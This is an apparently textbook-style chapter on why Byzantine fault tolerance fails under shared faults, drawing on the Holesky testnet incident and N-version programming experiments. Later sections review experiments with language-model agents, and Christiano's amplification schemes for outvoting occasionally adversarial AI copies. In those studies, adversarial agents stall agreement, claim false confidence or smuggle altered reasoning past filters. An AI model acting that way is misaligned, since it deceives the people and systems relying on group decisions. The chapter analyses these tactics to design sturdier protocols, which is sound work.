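Every protocol described so far assumes that at most t nodes are faulty, and none of the proofs depends on why nodes fail. The proofs cover every possible set of t faulty nodes, so their guarantees hold even if an attacker picks the worst set. They don't address how likely it is that more than t nodes will fail.

The likelihood that more than t nodes fail at once depends heavily on what the nodes have in common. If four nodes with t = 1 each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day, and they fail independently, two or more fail on the same day about once in 1,700 days. If all four run the same program and every failure comes from a bug that hits them all at once, this happens once in 100 days. Adding nodes helps only when failures are independent. With 100 nodes and t = 33, more than 33 independent failures on the same day would practically never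 happen, but the shared bug would still disable all 100 nodes once in 100 days.

A shared fault is a single cause, such as a common bug, that makes many nodes go wrong together and can make them go wrong in the same way. Nodes that break for unrelated reasons tend to send different messages, so they seldom produce 2t + 1 votes for the same bad value. Nodes with the same bug can easily do so, and in a group of 3t + 1 nodes, those votes are enough to decide the value without the other t nodes.

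A node that applies the wrong test to a block has departed from the protocol, so it counts as faulty even if it isn't malicious. Once more than t nodes do this, the protocol no longer guarantees external validity. The nodes may still agree, but on a value that the correct test would have rejected.

### A wrong address on Holesky

This happened in February 2025 on Holesky, a network where Ethereum's developers test software before using it on the main network. Ethereum nodes vote through validators, which are accounts that have deposited ETH, Ethereum's currency, as a stake, and votes count in proportion to stake. Each node runs two programs, a consensus client that handles the votes and an execution client that runs the transactions and checks each block. The incident involved five execution clients from separate teams: Geth, Nethermind, Besu, Erigon and Reth.

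The Pectra upgrade went live on the Holesky testnet at 21:55 UTC on 24 February. It required execution clients to recognise the deposit contract, the on-chain program that receives new validators' stakes. The contract's address differs between networks, and Geth, Nethermind and Besu did not have the right one for Holesky. According to EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident*, some clients fell back on an all-zero address and others used the main network's.

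About six minutes after the upgrade, a validator proposed a block that contained a deposit.

1. The proposer's client did not recognise the deposit contract, so the block recorded an empty list of deposits.
2. Geth, Nethermind and Besu ran the transactions, found no deposits either, and accepted the block.
3. Erigon and Reth found the deposit, saw that the block's record was wrong, and rejected it.

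Most of the stake was on nodes that ran the first three clients, so most validators went on building on the invalid block.

ChainSafe, which develops the Lodestar consensus client, controlled about 6% of the stake and used Geth for all of it. A separate bug had knocked some of its validators offline during the upgrade, and its engineers hurried to bring them back. ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* puts the vote for the invalid chain at 65% of the stake at 22:44 UTC, just short of the two-thirds Ethereum requires. By the time the engineers understood the problem, the vote had reached 71%. The increase is about the size of ChainSafe's share, so the validators it had just brought back may have supplied the missing votes.

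Ethereum's voting rule tolerates faulty validators holding up to just under a third of the stake. In this case, validators with more than twice that much stake were voting for a block that broke the rules.

### Justified or finalized

Accounts of the incident differ on how far the invalid chain got. Ethereum divides time into epochs of a little over six minutes, and in each epoch validators vote on a checkpoint, a block that stands for the chain up to that point. A checkpoint becomes justified when validators with two-thirds of the stake vote for it, and it normally becomes finalized when the next checkpoint is justified. Nodes treat a finalized block as permanent. Any two groups of validators with two-thirds of the stake share at least a third of it, so a rival checkpoint could be finalized only if validators with at least a third of the stake voted for both chains.

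The invalid chain was justified but not finalized. ChainSafe says in its post-mortem that the chain was justified and that it shut down all its validators at 23:24 UTC to keep the chain from being finalized. It credits Michael Sproul, of the consensus client Lighthouse, with taking Lighthouse's validators down earlier. Seri-Levi's analysis for the Lighthouse team, *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, and the Nimbus team's *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports* also place the bad block in a justified checkpoint. Tim Beiko of the Ethereum Foundation spoke of an "invalid, finalized chain" on a developers' call three days after the incident, according to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup*, but he was probably speaking loosely.

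The difference mattered for the recovery because when a checkpoint becomes final, Lighthouse deletes every branch that does not descend from it. Here, that would have included the valid chain.

### Two weeks to recover

The execution teams quickly released corrected software, but validators could not take back the votes they had already cast. Each vote links a justified checkpoint to a newer one that the validator supports. Ethereum slashes a validator, taking part of its stake and expelling it, if it votes for two different checkpoints in the same epoch or if the two checkpoints in one of its votes surround those in another.

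Call the last justified checkpoint before the split 0. Suppose a validator on the invalid chain voted from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 2, and then installed the correction. The valid chain has no justified checkpoint after 0, so every vote on it has to start there:

- A vote from 0 to 2 would be the validator's second vote in epoch 2.
- A vote from 0 to 5 would span its earlier vote from 1 to 2.

Either vote would get the validator slashed. *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* explains that such a validator has to wait until the other chain justifies later checkpoints without its vote. But Beiko estimated that only about 10% of the stake was on the valid chain, far short of the two-thirds needed to justify a checkpoint. The slashing rule is meant to stop validators from supporting two chains at once, and it applies even if they are correcting a mistake.

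Even nodes with corrected software had trouble finding the valid chain. Seri-Levi explains that consensus clients follow the chain with the most votes, do not check its transactions while catching up, and ignore any block that does not descend from a justified checkpoint they have seen. These rules led them back to the invalid chain. Lighthouse and Lodestar had to add an option that let operators reject the bad block manually. Nodes also keep old data until the chain finalizes, and disk use on some Lighthouse nodes grew from about 20 gigabytes to more than a terabyte. Two days after the split, the valid chain was gaining only four to eight of a possible 32 blocks per epoch, according to *Holesky Incident Debrief Notes*.

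The developers eventually asked operators to accept the penalty. On 27 February, EthStaker told validator operators not to remove their slashing protection, the safeguard that stops a validator from sending conflicting votes. The next day it told them to remove it. EtherWorld estimates that about 400,000 validators were slashed. CoinDesk (2025) reported that finality returned on 10 March, two weeks after the upgrade.

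One developer on the call objected that this plan could never work on the main network, where stakers would not agree to lose most of the staked ETH. The developers could not have told from the votes which chain to rescue. They worked that out by comparing the clients' settings with the address Holesky actually used.

### One specification, several clients

ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses* reports that Besu attributed its omission to the specification for the new deposit procedure, which gave only the main network's address. Each team had to find and enter the Holesky address on its own, and three of the five failed to do so correctly.

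Nine days later the same feature caused trouble on Sepolia, another test network. Beiko (2025) reports in *Sepolia Pectra Incident Update* that many execution clients could not include transactions in their blocks. Geth's developers explain that their client was written to accept only records of size 576 from the deposit contract, but Sepolia's contract also produced records of size 32. Geth treated these as errors and produced empty blocks. Validators restored normal service after about six and a half hours.

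Separately written programs can share faults. Forty years earlier, two computer scientists had tested how often this happens.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the outputs determines the result. The method is expected to be highly reliable because programs written independently are assumed to fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

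Knight and Leveson gave students at two universities a specification for part of a missile defence system. The program had to read simulated radar data, evaluate 15 conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and wrote 27 versions, nine from Virginia and 18 from California. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

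Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1% of the inputs. But versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The right-hand column below is calculated from each version's own failure rate, assuming independence.

| Versions that failed on the same input | Observed inputs | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
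| exactly two | 551 | about 126 |
| three or more | 704 | fewer than one |

On each of two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed. Which university a version came from did not seem to matter, since the common faults examined in the first analysis all involved versions from both.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when numbers have limited precision. Others forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson concluded that neither mistake came from the specification, which had already been used in an earlier experiment that exposed its ambiguities. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

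Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 700 per million inputs for a single version and 40 per million for a vote among three. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input per million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the failure rate of the vote by a factor of about 40.

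### What the defenders replied

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent the method, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph objected that the experiment's students had written small programs without a prescribed development method, that 200 test cases were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for different designs. Their own experiment used six programs in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

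Knight and Leveson replied that the number of identical faults does not measure independence. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, as many did in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and their critics had not published the failure rates needed to check for this. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that the critics' 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which made the programs more alike. A NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities used development methods close to the critics'. Its analysts, including Kelly, also rejected independence, which makes it hard to blame the original result on careless programming.

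Joseph had a better point about how Knight and Leveson counted failures. They counted a vote as failed whenever a majority of the versions failed, even if the wrong outputs differed. Joseph argued that a system gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson answered that a program also fails if it gives no output when one is required, since otherwise any program could be made as reliable as desired by having it abort every time. Both points are sound and matter for consensus, because a stalled vote violates termination and matching errors can lead to a wrong decision. The table counts both kinds of failure together, so it does not show how often a majority would have agreed on the same wrong output.

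One small application also does not settle how much failures overlap in general, as Knight and Leveson said themselves. Lyu later worked on another experiment, and Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described fault correlation as debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

### List what the nodes have in common

Engineers cannot measure the overlap directly in very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the failure rates such systems require. Engineers can instead list everything that several nodes depend on and count the nodes that depend on each item. The list should include programs, specifications, settings, software libraries, test cases, data sources, operators and hosting companies. A single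 fault in any item that more than t nodes depend on can break the guarantee.

The five execution clients on Holesky were separate programs, but all of them were based on one specification, which contained no Holesky address. A list of the clients would have shown this shared dependency only if it also included the specification.

Making the list takes staff time, and it has to be redone after every upgrade. It will also miss things, some of which checks at startup can catch. Besu's developers recommend that a client stop with an error when a setting is missing instead of falling back on a default. This reduces availability somewhat, but a client that refuses to start before an upgrade is easier to deal with than one that accepts bad blocks afterwards.

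Besu's developers also want execution clients to use a common configuration. That would prevent three teams from leaving out the same address, but a wrong address in it could cause the same fault in all five clients, and no client would then differ from the rest and expose the error. I would want at least one team to check the entries against the network itself.

### Limit the share of any one client

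If every other validator works properly, the damage from one faulty client depends on how much of the stake runs it:

| Stake on the faulty client | If the client stops | If it accepts an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a third | the others can still finalize | the others can still finalize the valid chain |
| Between a third and two-thirds | finality stops | neither chain can finalize |
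| More than two-thirds | finality stops | the invalid chain can finalize |

The case in the first row occurred on Ethereum's main network on 4 December 2025, because of a bug in Prysm, a consensus client. Prysm nodes received votes that referred to an old block and tried to check them by recomputing past states of the chain. Some attempted this hundreds of times at once and ran out of resources. Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems* reports that participation fell as low as 75%, that 248 of 1,344 blocks went missing, and that validators lost about 382 ETH in rewards. The drop in participation roughly matched Prysm's share of the network, according to *Post Fusaka issues summary*. Validators running other clients still had more than two-thirds of the stake, and Offchain Labs says the mix of clients prevented any noticeable effect on users.

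Prysm did not accept an invalid block, so the incident tested only what happens when a client stops. It also left the network less evenly divided among clients. Offchain Labs warns that Lighthouse may have had more than 56% of the network a week later. A similar failure in Lighthouse would have stopped finality.

A limit on each client is not enough if several clients have the same weakness. In May 2023, old votes overloaded both Prysm and Teku, another consensus client. Prysm had about 33% of the network, but participation fell to 30.7%, and finality stopped twice. On Holesky, an equal split among the five execution clients would have put 60% of the stake on the three faulty ones. That is too little to justify the invalid chain, but the remaining 40% could not have finalized the valid one either, so the network would have stalled. A stall is easier to repair than a justified invalid chain.

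Diversity takes more money and work, both to write the software and to run it. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the cost of N independent versions at around N times that of one, although language models have made writing programs much cheaper. Language models also make errors in common, and a later section gives measurements of this. Operators also have to maintain several setups. After Holesky, ChainSafe planned to divide its validators equally among all five execution clients. Besu's developers, who had been running five consensus clients, found that so many configurations took too much time in a crisis and decided to keep two.

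### Investigate when a minority objects

Erigon and Reth were outvoted on Holesky, but they were right. An engineer can't learn this from a vote count, but can find it out by looking up which check failed and comparing it with the specification. An objection deserves particular attention when every node running one client rejects a block and every node running another accepts it, because that pattern suggests a fault in the software rather than in a few machines.

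Lighthouse's developers acted on the warning early and kept their validators from voting for the invalid chain. ChainSafe restarted its validators before investigating, which left them with votes they could not reverse. ChainSafe now advises operators to check a chain before helping to finalize it.

Some objections are false alarms. In December 2025, an unusually compiled copy of Nethermind wrongly reported a main-network block as invalid. If every objection stopped the network, one faulty node could stop it at any time, and the protocol would no longer guarantee termination. A less drastic response is to alert an engineer and delay only the actions that are hard to undo, such as large payments. This still requires someone on call and makes some users wait.

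Stopping does less harm when a system has a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, a large enough difference between two programs' results disconnected the system that controlled the slats and flaps, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to land safely.

All of these responses depend on at least one program getting the answer right. If Erigon and Reth had also lacked the Holesky address, no client would have rejected the block, and the fault might have gone unnoticed until the operator of a new validator asked about a missing deposit.

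## Running agreement protocols among language-model agents

Language models can also serve as the nodes. A developer might run seven agents, each a language model with its own prompt and message history, and want them to agree on one answer. The developer can build this in two ways, and the proofs in earlier sections cover only the second.

In the first design, the agents negotiate. Each agent reads the others' messages, writes a reply, and judges for itself whether the group has agreed. A prompt replaces the protocol, and nobody has proved that models given such a prompt will reach agreement.

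In the second design, the model only supplies an input. Ordinary code running on each agent broadcasts the answers, agrees on a list of them and applies a fixed function to that list. The usual guarantees then hold whatever the honest agents' models write, and the developer chooses the validity condition. For example, six agents choosing among four options can tolerate one faulty agent under partial synchrony and still guarantee that an honest agent proposed the decision.

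### Negotiating over a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested the first design with a game in which no answer is better than any other. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. A round goes as follows:

1. Each agent reads a summary of the previous round and sends everyone a number and a short justification.
2. Each agent reads the new proposals and votes to stop or continue.
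3. The game ends if two-thirds of all agents vote to stop. Otherwise another round begins, up to a limit of 50.

A run counts as "valid consensus" if all honest agents end with the same number and at least one of them started with it. The second condition is honest-input validity. The simulator checks it only after the run and does not prevent the agents from settling on another number. The score measures agreement and validity, but it cannot measure accuracy because there is no right answer.

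If no agent is faulty, a few lines of code can solve the game in one round by having each agent send its number to the others and adopt the smallest. The language models reached valid consensus in only 41.6% of 600 runs without adversaries. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. One version of the prompt warned that malicious agents might be present, although none were. Omitting the warning raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 59.1% to 75.4% and halved its convergence time.

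Most failures were still timeouts when Berdoz and colleagues added one to four adversaries to a group of eight honest agents. Even one adversary made valid consensus much rarer, but the groups seldom stopped on an invalid result.

The set-up partly explains why timeouts were so common. The adversaries' prompt stated that they would win if the deadline passed without agreement, and it recommended voting to continue. The stopping rule also counted every agent, so with four adversaries among twelve agents, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round. Adversaries instructed to make the group adopt a particular number might have produced more corrupted values and fewer timeouts. Berdoz and colleagues tested only one adversary strategy, on two models from one family, and their adversaries could not send different messages to different agents.

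No protocol could have guaranteed the result the game required when adversaries were present. With 51 possible numbers, honest-input validity needs at least 52 nodes to tolerate one fault, even in a synchronous network. But range validity would have been easy to achieve, because every agent saw the same proposals and code could have taken their median after one round.

### Discarding extreme values

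Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, add a coded filter to the negotiation. Fifteen honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, play a similar game for a fixed number of rounds. Some adversaries try to raise the group's numbers and others try to lower them. Before an agent sees the latest proposals, the filter removes the t lowest and the t highest. The model then chooses its next number from what is left.

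Without the filter, agreement often failed even when fewer than a third of the agents were faulty. In one set of ten trials with two adversaries, the honest agents agreed in only one. With the filter, they agreed in all ten, and in nearly every trial of the main experiment.

Anand and Pappas use "valid consensus" to mean only that all honest agents hold the same number at the end. They scored agreement alone, so a protocol in which every honest agent always outputs 0 would get a perfect score.

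The filter does not enforce range validity either. If at most t agents are faulty, every number the filter keeps lies within the range of the honest proposals, for the same reason that a median does. A classical protocol would then average these numbers, which keeps the result in range. Here the language model picks the next number, and no code prevents it from picking one outside the honest range.

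Even with averaging, the filter would not make the numbers right, because it discards values for being unusual. If the true value is 40, and fourteen agents estimate about 12 while one estimates 40, the filter removes the 40. When Anand and Pappas set the filter to remove six numbers from each end in a test with no adversaries, so that it discarded only honest values, agreement rose from 60% to 100% of ten trials.

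The adversaries were also easy to filter out, because they pushed towards the ends of the scale and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that an adversary could evade it by proposing numbers within the range of the honest agents' numbers.

### Ranking answers by score

A filter like this needs values that it can sort, and sentences have no highest and lowest. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, sorts answers by their scores instead. The system, DecentLLMs, follows the second design:

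1. Worker agents each write an answer without seeing the others.
2. Evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts, with up to 20 points for each.
3. The evaluators exchange their scores by reliable broadcast, so all honest evaluators hold the same scores.
4. For each answer, code computes the geometric median of the evaluators' score lists, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

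In DecentLLMs, the honest evaluators agree because they apply the same function to the same scores. A small enough minority of faulty evaluators cannot move an answer's combined score arbitrarily far from the honest evaluators' scores. But the protocol enforces no validity condition on the answer itself, so a faulty worker's answer can win if the honest evaluators score it highly.

Jo measured accuracy on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. DecentLLMs got 71 right, compared with 64 for voting with a two-thirds quorum and 50 for majority voting. But Jo did not run the two voting systems, in which agents vote on one leader's answer at a time. Jo assumed instead that agents with worse answers would vote for the leader's. Under that assumption, an answer about a third of the way down the ranking would win two-thirds of the votes, and one halfway down would win a majority.

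With nine workers, the experiment therefore compares the evaluators' first choice with their fourth and fifth choices. It shows that the evaluators' ranking carries information about which answers are right, but not that ranking beats a real vote on the answer letters. Most of the evaluators were also much stronger models than the workers, so their own knowledge may explain much of the result.

The ranking was unreliable. In one example that Jo details, the winning answer was right, but a wrong answer ranked fourth with a score of 83, while another right answer scored only 56.

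Jo then added faulty evaluators that gave full marks to a faulty worker and zero to everyone else. The eight honest evaluators withstood six of them, but with seven, the faulty worker won, even though honest evaluators were still in the majority. This is probably because seven identical score lists pull the geometric median towards a single point, while the honest lists differ and partly cancel out. A plain median of the total scores would have prevented the faulty worker from winning in this case, giving 66 to each of the two best answers, both correct, and 39 to the faulty worker's.

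### Confidence that a faulty agent can invent

In other systems, such as CP-WBFT, each agent attaches a confidence figure to its answer, and the agents give more weight to answers with high confidence. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, object that this relies on faulty agents reporting their confidence honestly. If nodes set their own weights, a single faulty node can outweigh several honest ones, so t faulty nodes are no longer limited to t votes, as they are when each node has one vote.

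Lee and colleagues propose Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers and its own. It discards the worst of the answers that score below its own, up to a fixed number. It then rewrites its answer in light of the rest, and the process repeats for six rounds.

They tested both methods with groups of seven, in which the adversaries gave poor answers and claimed complete confidence. The table shows how often the strongest honest agents were right before and after the exchange, when every agent could talk to every other:

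| Questions | Strong honest agents | Adversaries | Confidence weighting | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems from MATH | four GPT-4o mini | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 commonsense questions | four GPT-5 | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | four Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 (mathematics) | four GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

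(In the first three rows, two weaker honest agents made up the rest of the group.)

The last row also shows that confidence weighting does not enforce strong validity. All the honest agents started with the right answer to every problem, but they abandoned it on nine out of ten.

SAC did far better, but on those problems it was still worse than a simple majority vote on the agents' first answers, which would have scored 100% because four of the seven agents were right from the start. SAC also uses 91 language-model calls per question, compared with seven for a vote.

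SAC enforces neither agreement nor a validity condition on the outcome, since each agent finishes with its own answer. Lee and colleagues prove the narrower guarantee that, on a suitably connected network, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high, by that agent's own judgement, as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This guarantee is of little use if the agent judges badly. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent may reject its neighbours' correct answers and stay wrong.

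They also define "Byzantine" more broadly than most work on consensus. An agent that follows the protocol but gives a wrong answer counts as Byzantine, as does an agent that lies. Unlike the usual definition, this connects the fault limit to whether answers are true. But every wrong agent then counts toward the limit, so one misconception shared by many agents can put the group over it.

### When are two answers the same?

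The systems above were tested on questions with short answers that code can compare. When answers are free text, a protocol again treats two wordings of the same answer as different values. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu and Ounis (2026) built a protocol to test whether a group can certify that its members meant the same thing.

In their main tests, ten agents, two of them faulty, check a claim about the climate. Each agent gives a verdict (support, refute or insufficient evidence) and explains its reasoning. Code then takes over:

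1. It picks the verdict with the most votes and gives up if fewer than 2t + 1 agents, here five, chose it.
2. An encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, converts each of those agents' proposals into a direction in space. The code looks for at least five that point in nearly the same direction.
3. If it finds them, it combines them and rounds the result, so that all nodes should hold identical bytes. Five agents sign this record along with the verdict.
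4. If it doesn't find them, five agents sign the verdict alone, as long as it leads by at least one vote.

Xu and Ounis separate four claims that someone might make about a signed record:

- All honest nodes hold the same record. This requires the encoder to give exactly the same output on every machine, and in their test a second software environment gave very slightly different numbers.
- At least 2t + 1 agents signed it, so at least t + 1 honest ones did.
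- The combined meaning is close to that of the honest texts behind it. This applies only to records made in step 3.
- The verdict is the one that the largest number of honest agents gave.

The protocol guarantees the last of these, voting validity, only if the winning verdict leads by more than t votes. Requiring such a lead reduced the share of rounds that produced a record from 90% to 72%. All four claims can hold even when the verdict is false. On 14 of 50 tasks, the honest agents' favourite differed from the benchmark's label. Xu and Ounis attribute these differences to labels that go beyond what the evidence shown to the agents supports.

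They also found a round in which their protocol certified the wrong side. Five honest agents had voted "insufficient" and three had voted "support". Both faulty agents voted "support", which tied the vote at five each, and the tie-breaking rule favoured "support". The five supporters' texts were close enough together for the protocol to issue a full certificate for a verdict that most honest agents had rejected. Also requiring a lead of at least one vote in step 3 would have prevented this.

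Comparing meanings cannot make the verdict safer than a careful vote count would. In a group of ten agents with two faults, closeness of meaning guarantees the honest agents' verdict only if at least seven agents are in the close group. The runner-up then has at most three votes, and the resulting lead of at least four is enough to guarantee the verdict without looking at the texts. Xu and Ounis prove this in general. In their data, the lead predicted whether a verdict matched the honest agents' favourite, but closeness did not.

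Comparing meanings could still help keep bad reasoning out of the record. Xu and Ounis tested this with attacks that kept the honest verdict but altered the argument, for example by turning a claim about some years into a claim about all years. In a pilot with 40 attacks, 70% to 100% of each type got into the group that backed the record. Honest agents' explanations varied so much that a limit loose enough to admit most of them also admitted the attacks. Counting shared words separated the attacks from honest proposals better than the encoder did. But an adversary could copy the honest agents' vocabulary while changing the meaning, which they did not test.

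Restricting what the agents could write helped most. When Xu and Ounis limited answers to six words in a small test with eight tasks, the typical distance between honest answers fell to about a twentieth of the distance for free text, while the attacks stayed as far from the honest answers as before. The honest answers were then nearly identical strings, which ordinary code can compare without an encoder.

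### Confident agreement on false claims

Agents can also agree on something false when none of them is an adversary. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, changed their confidence in a claim after hearing how confident another agent was. The claims included 15 true statements and 15 popular falsehoods, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory. Each group consisted of copies of a model that negotiated without a protocol to enforce validity. Dhayalkar tracked whether the copies converged and whether they came to believe the false claims.

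In classical averaging, an agent's new value always lies between its own previous value and its neighbour's. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the language models' updates fell outside that interval. Models also change their stated confidence when no other agent has spoken, and allowing for this lowers the range to 4% to 38%. The filter that Anand and Pappas used cannot prevent these updates, because it controls only what an agent reads.

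If each round of discussion raises a group's average confidence by three percentage points, a group that starts at 30% reaches 90% after 20 rounds. The smallest model moved much faster. An exchange between two copies of it raised their average confidence by about 23 points on true claims and 25 on false ones. The rise was about the same for both, so the copies were not weighing evidence.

Dhayalkar ran real groups of twelve agents for eight rounds, then used the measured updates to simulate groups of 10,000. Copies of the two smallest models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reliably became confident in false claims. Copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B did so in 83% and 88% of simulated runs, and their real groups finished at average confidences of 73% and 79%. Groups of the other four models ended below 50% confidence on false claims. Llama-3.1-8B's real groups finished at 14%,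 but Mistral-7B's finished at 47%, which is closer to indecision than rejection. Qwen2.5-3B tended to lower its confidence in every claim, and its real groups also ended below 50% on a true claim.

The choice of model mattered far more than which agents could communicate. Rearranging the connections in the real groups changed a model's final confidence in false claims by at most 11 points, while switching models changed it by up to 82. In the simulations, Dhayalkar also fixed up to 10% of the agents at 95% confidence in the claim. These agents barely changed the average confidence but often prevented the group from agreeing, much as the adversaries did in the number game.

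If the discussion leads all the honest agents to believe the same false answer, running a sound agreement protocol afterward would not correct it, because strong validity would require the group to decide on that answer.

Dhayalkar suggests that developers test how a pair of copies responds to known falsehoods before deploying a group. But the average shift can mislead when it is close to zero. Across all the starting points tested, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B lowered their confidence in false claims by an average of 2.5 and 1.5 points, yet their groups still came to believe them. A test with a real group would have revealed this. The real groups discussed only two of the false claims, and the 10,000-agent results are simulations. Larger models may behave differently, since size did not predict the outcome even among the eight models tested.

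## Calculating what a majority of AI copies adds

In Dhayalkar's experiments, copies of a model persuaded one another to accept false claims. A developer can prevent this by having each copy answer separately and using ordinary code to count the votes. The majority's advantage over a single answer then depends mostly on whether the copies get the same questions wrong.

### Several runs in place of one

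In 2016, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed combining several runs of an AI system so that the group misbehaves less often than a single run, which he called reliability amplification. He needed it for a larger plan in which many weak agents work together on tasks too hard for any one of them. Such a group is more capable than its members but less reliable, because one bad decision can spoil the whole result. In an example from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, each decision goes wrong 1% of the time, and a combination of ten goes wrong 9.6% of the time.

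In Christiano's failure model, each newly started agent has probability 1 − ε of behaving well on every input and probability ε of being adversarial. The aim is to build a group of such agents whose probability of failure is much lower than ε.

His simplest scheme uses three agents. They talk for a while, each proposes an action, and each then votes for all the proposals it approves of. The group picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. If ε is 1% and the draws are independent, there are three cases:

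- All three agents are good 97.03% of the time, and the group acts well.
- One agent is adversarial 2.94% of the time.
- Two or three are adversarial 0.03% of the time, and the group probably fails.

The overall failure rate depends on the middle case. If the good agents can't recognise the bad proposal, the group picks it a third of the time, and the failure rate is still 1%. If they always recognise it, the rate falls to about 0.03%.

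That figure comes from multiplying ε by itself, which is valid only if the agents fail independently. In a later note, *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines copies of himself that each feel "an irresistible urge to watch the world burn" on one day in a million. He thinks a group could probably reduce this to one day in a billion, since even a large group is very unlikely to have more than one bad member. With 45 independent copies, the chance that two are bad on the same day is about one in a billion. With 1,000 copies it is about one in two million, so a group that size would have to withstand more than one bad member to reach one in a billion.

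AI copies fail independently when the failure comes from the random choice of words, which is made anew in each run, but not when training put the failure into the weights, because every copy has the same weights.

Christiano names two further difficulties. First, engineers who run a computation three times and take the majority assume there is one right result. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the agents that gave good answers can't agree on one, the group may be unable to identify the bad one. Second, the agents need roughly equal abilities, because a much cleverer adversary could steer the others. Yes/no questions avoid the problem of many good answers, so the calculations below start with them.

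### When the question causes the failure

In this failure model, a good agent is good on every input. Christiano treats inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. One of his examples is an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". If nine copies of that agent read the phrase, all nine fail, so a vote among them can't help.

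Christiano prefers to measure security by how hard bad inputs are to find rather than how common they are. A phrase that causes wrong answers has almost no effect on average accuracy if it occurs in one question per million, but an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every question.

As a remedy, he suggested splitting each input among many copies so that no copy reads all of it. He later added that this cannot work on its own.

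Even without an attacker, a misconception in the training data can make every copy fail on an ordinary question. This kind of shared fault matters most for a vote.

### Nine independent copies

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result about majorities in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, the theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

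For N copies that are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than N/2,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k copies are right. For nine copies that are each right 80% of the time, the terms are:

| Copies that are right | Ways to choose them | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 126 | 6.6% |
| 6 | 84 | 17.6% |
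| 7 | 36 | 30.2% |
| 8 | 9 | 30.2% |
| 9 | 1 | 13.4% |
| Majority right | | 98.0% |

Nine copies therefore cut the error rate from 20% to 2%. Three copies would be wrong 10.4% of the time, and 25 copies 0.04%. When all nine agree, they are wrong about four times in a million.

Keeping the copies apart does not make them statistically independent. According to the encyclopedia, voters who don't influence one another can still be statistically dependent. They may have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same methods, and such common causes make them right or wrong together. AI copies share their prompt, their training data and all their weights.

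### Add a shared fault

Suppose that all copies are wrong on the same 10% of questions. On the other 90%, the copies err independently, and each is right 88.9% of the time (8/9). One copy is still right 80% of the time, because 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8, so a developer who tests a single copy can't tell this situation from the previous one.

On the ordinary questions, the majority of nine is right 99.86% of the time, by the same formula with p = 8/9. On the faulty questions it is never right. Overall it is right

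0.9 × 0.9986 = 89.9%

of the time. The error rate is now 10% instead of 2%. Extra copies can only improve the 99.86%, so no number of them brings the total above 90%.

A later jury theorem in the encyclopedia covers this situation by treating votes as independent only once the shared circumstances are fixed, and by allowing some circumstances to mislead the voters. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. In the example, this limit is 90%.

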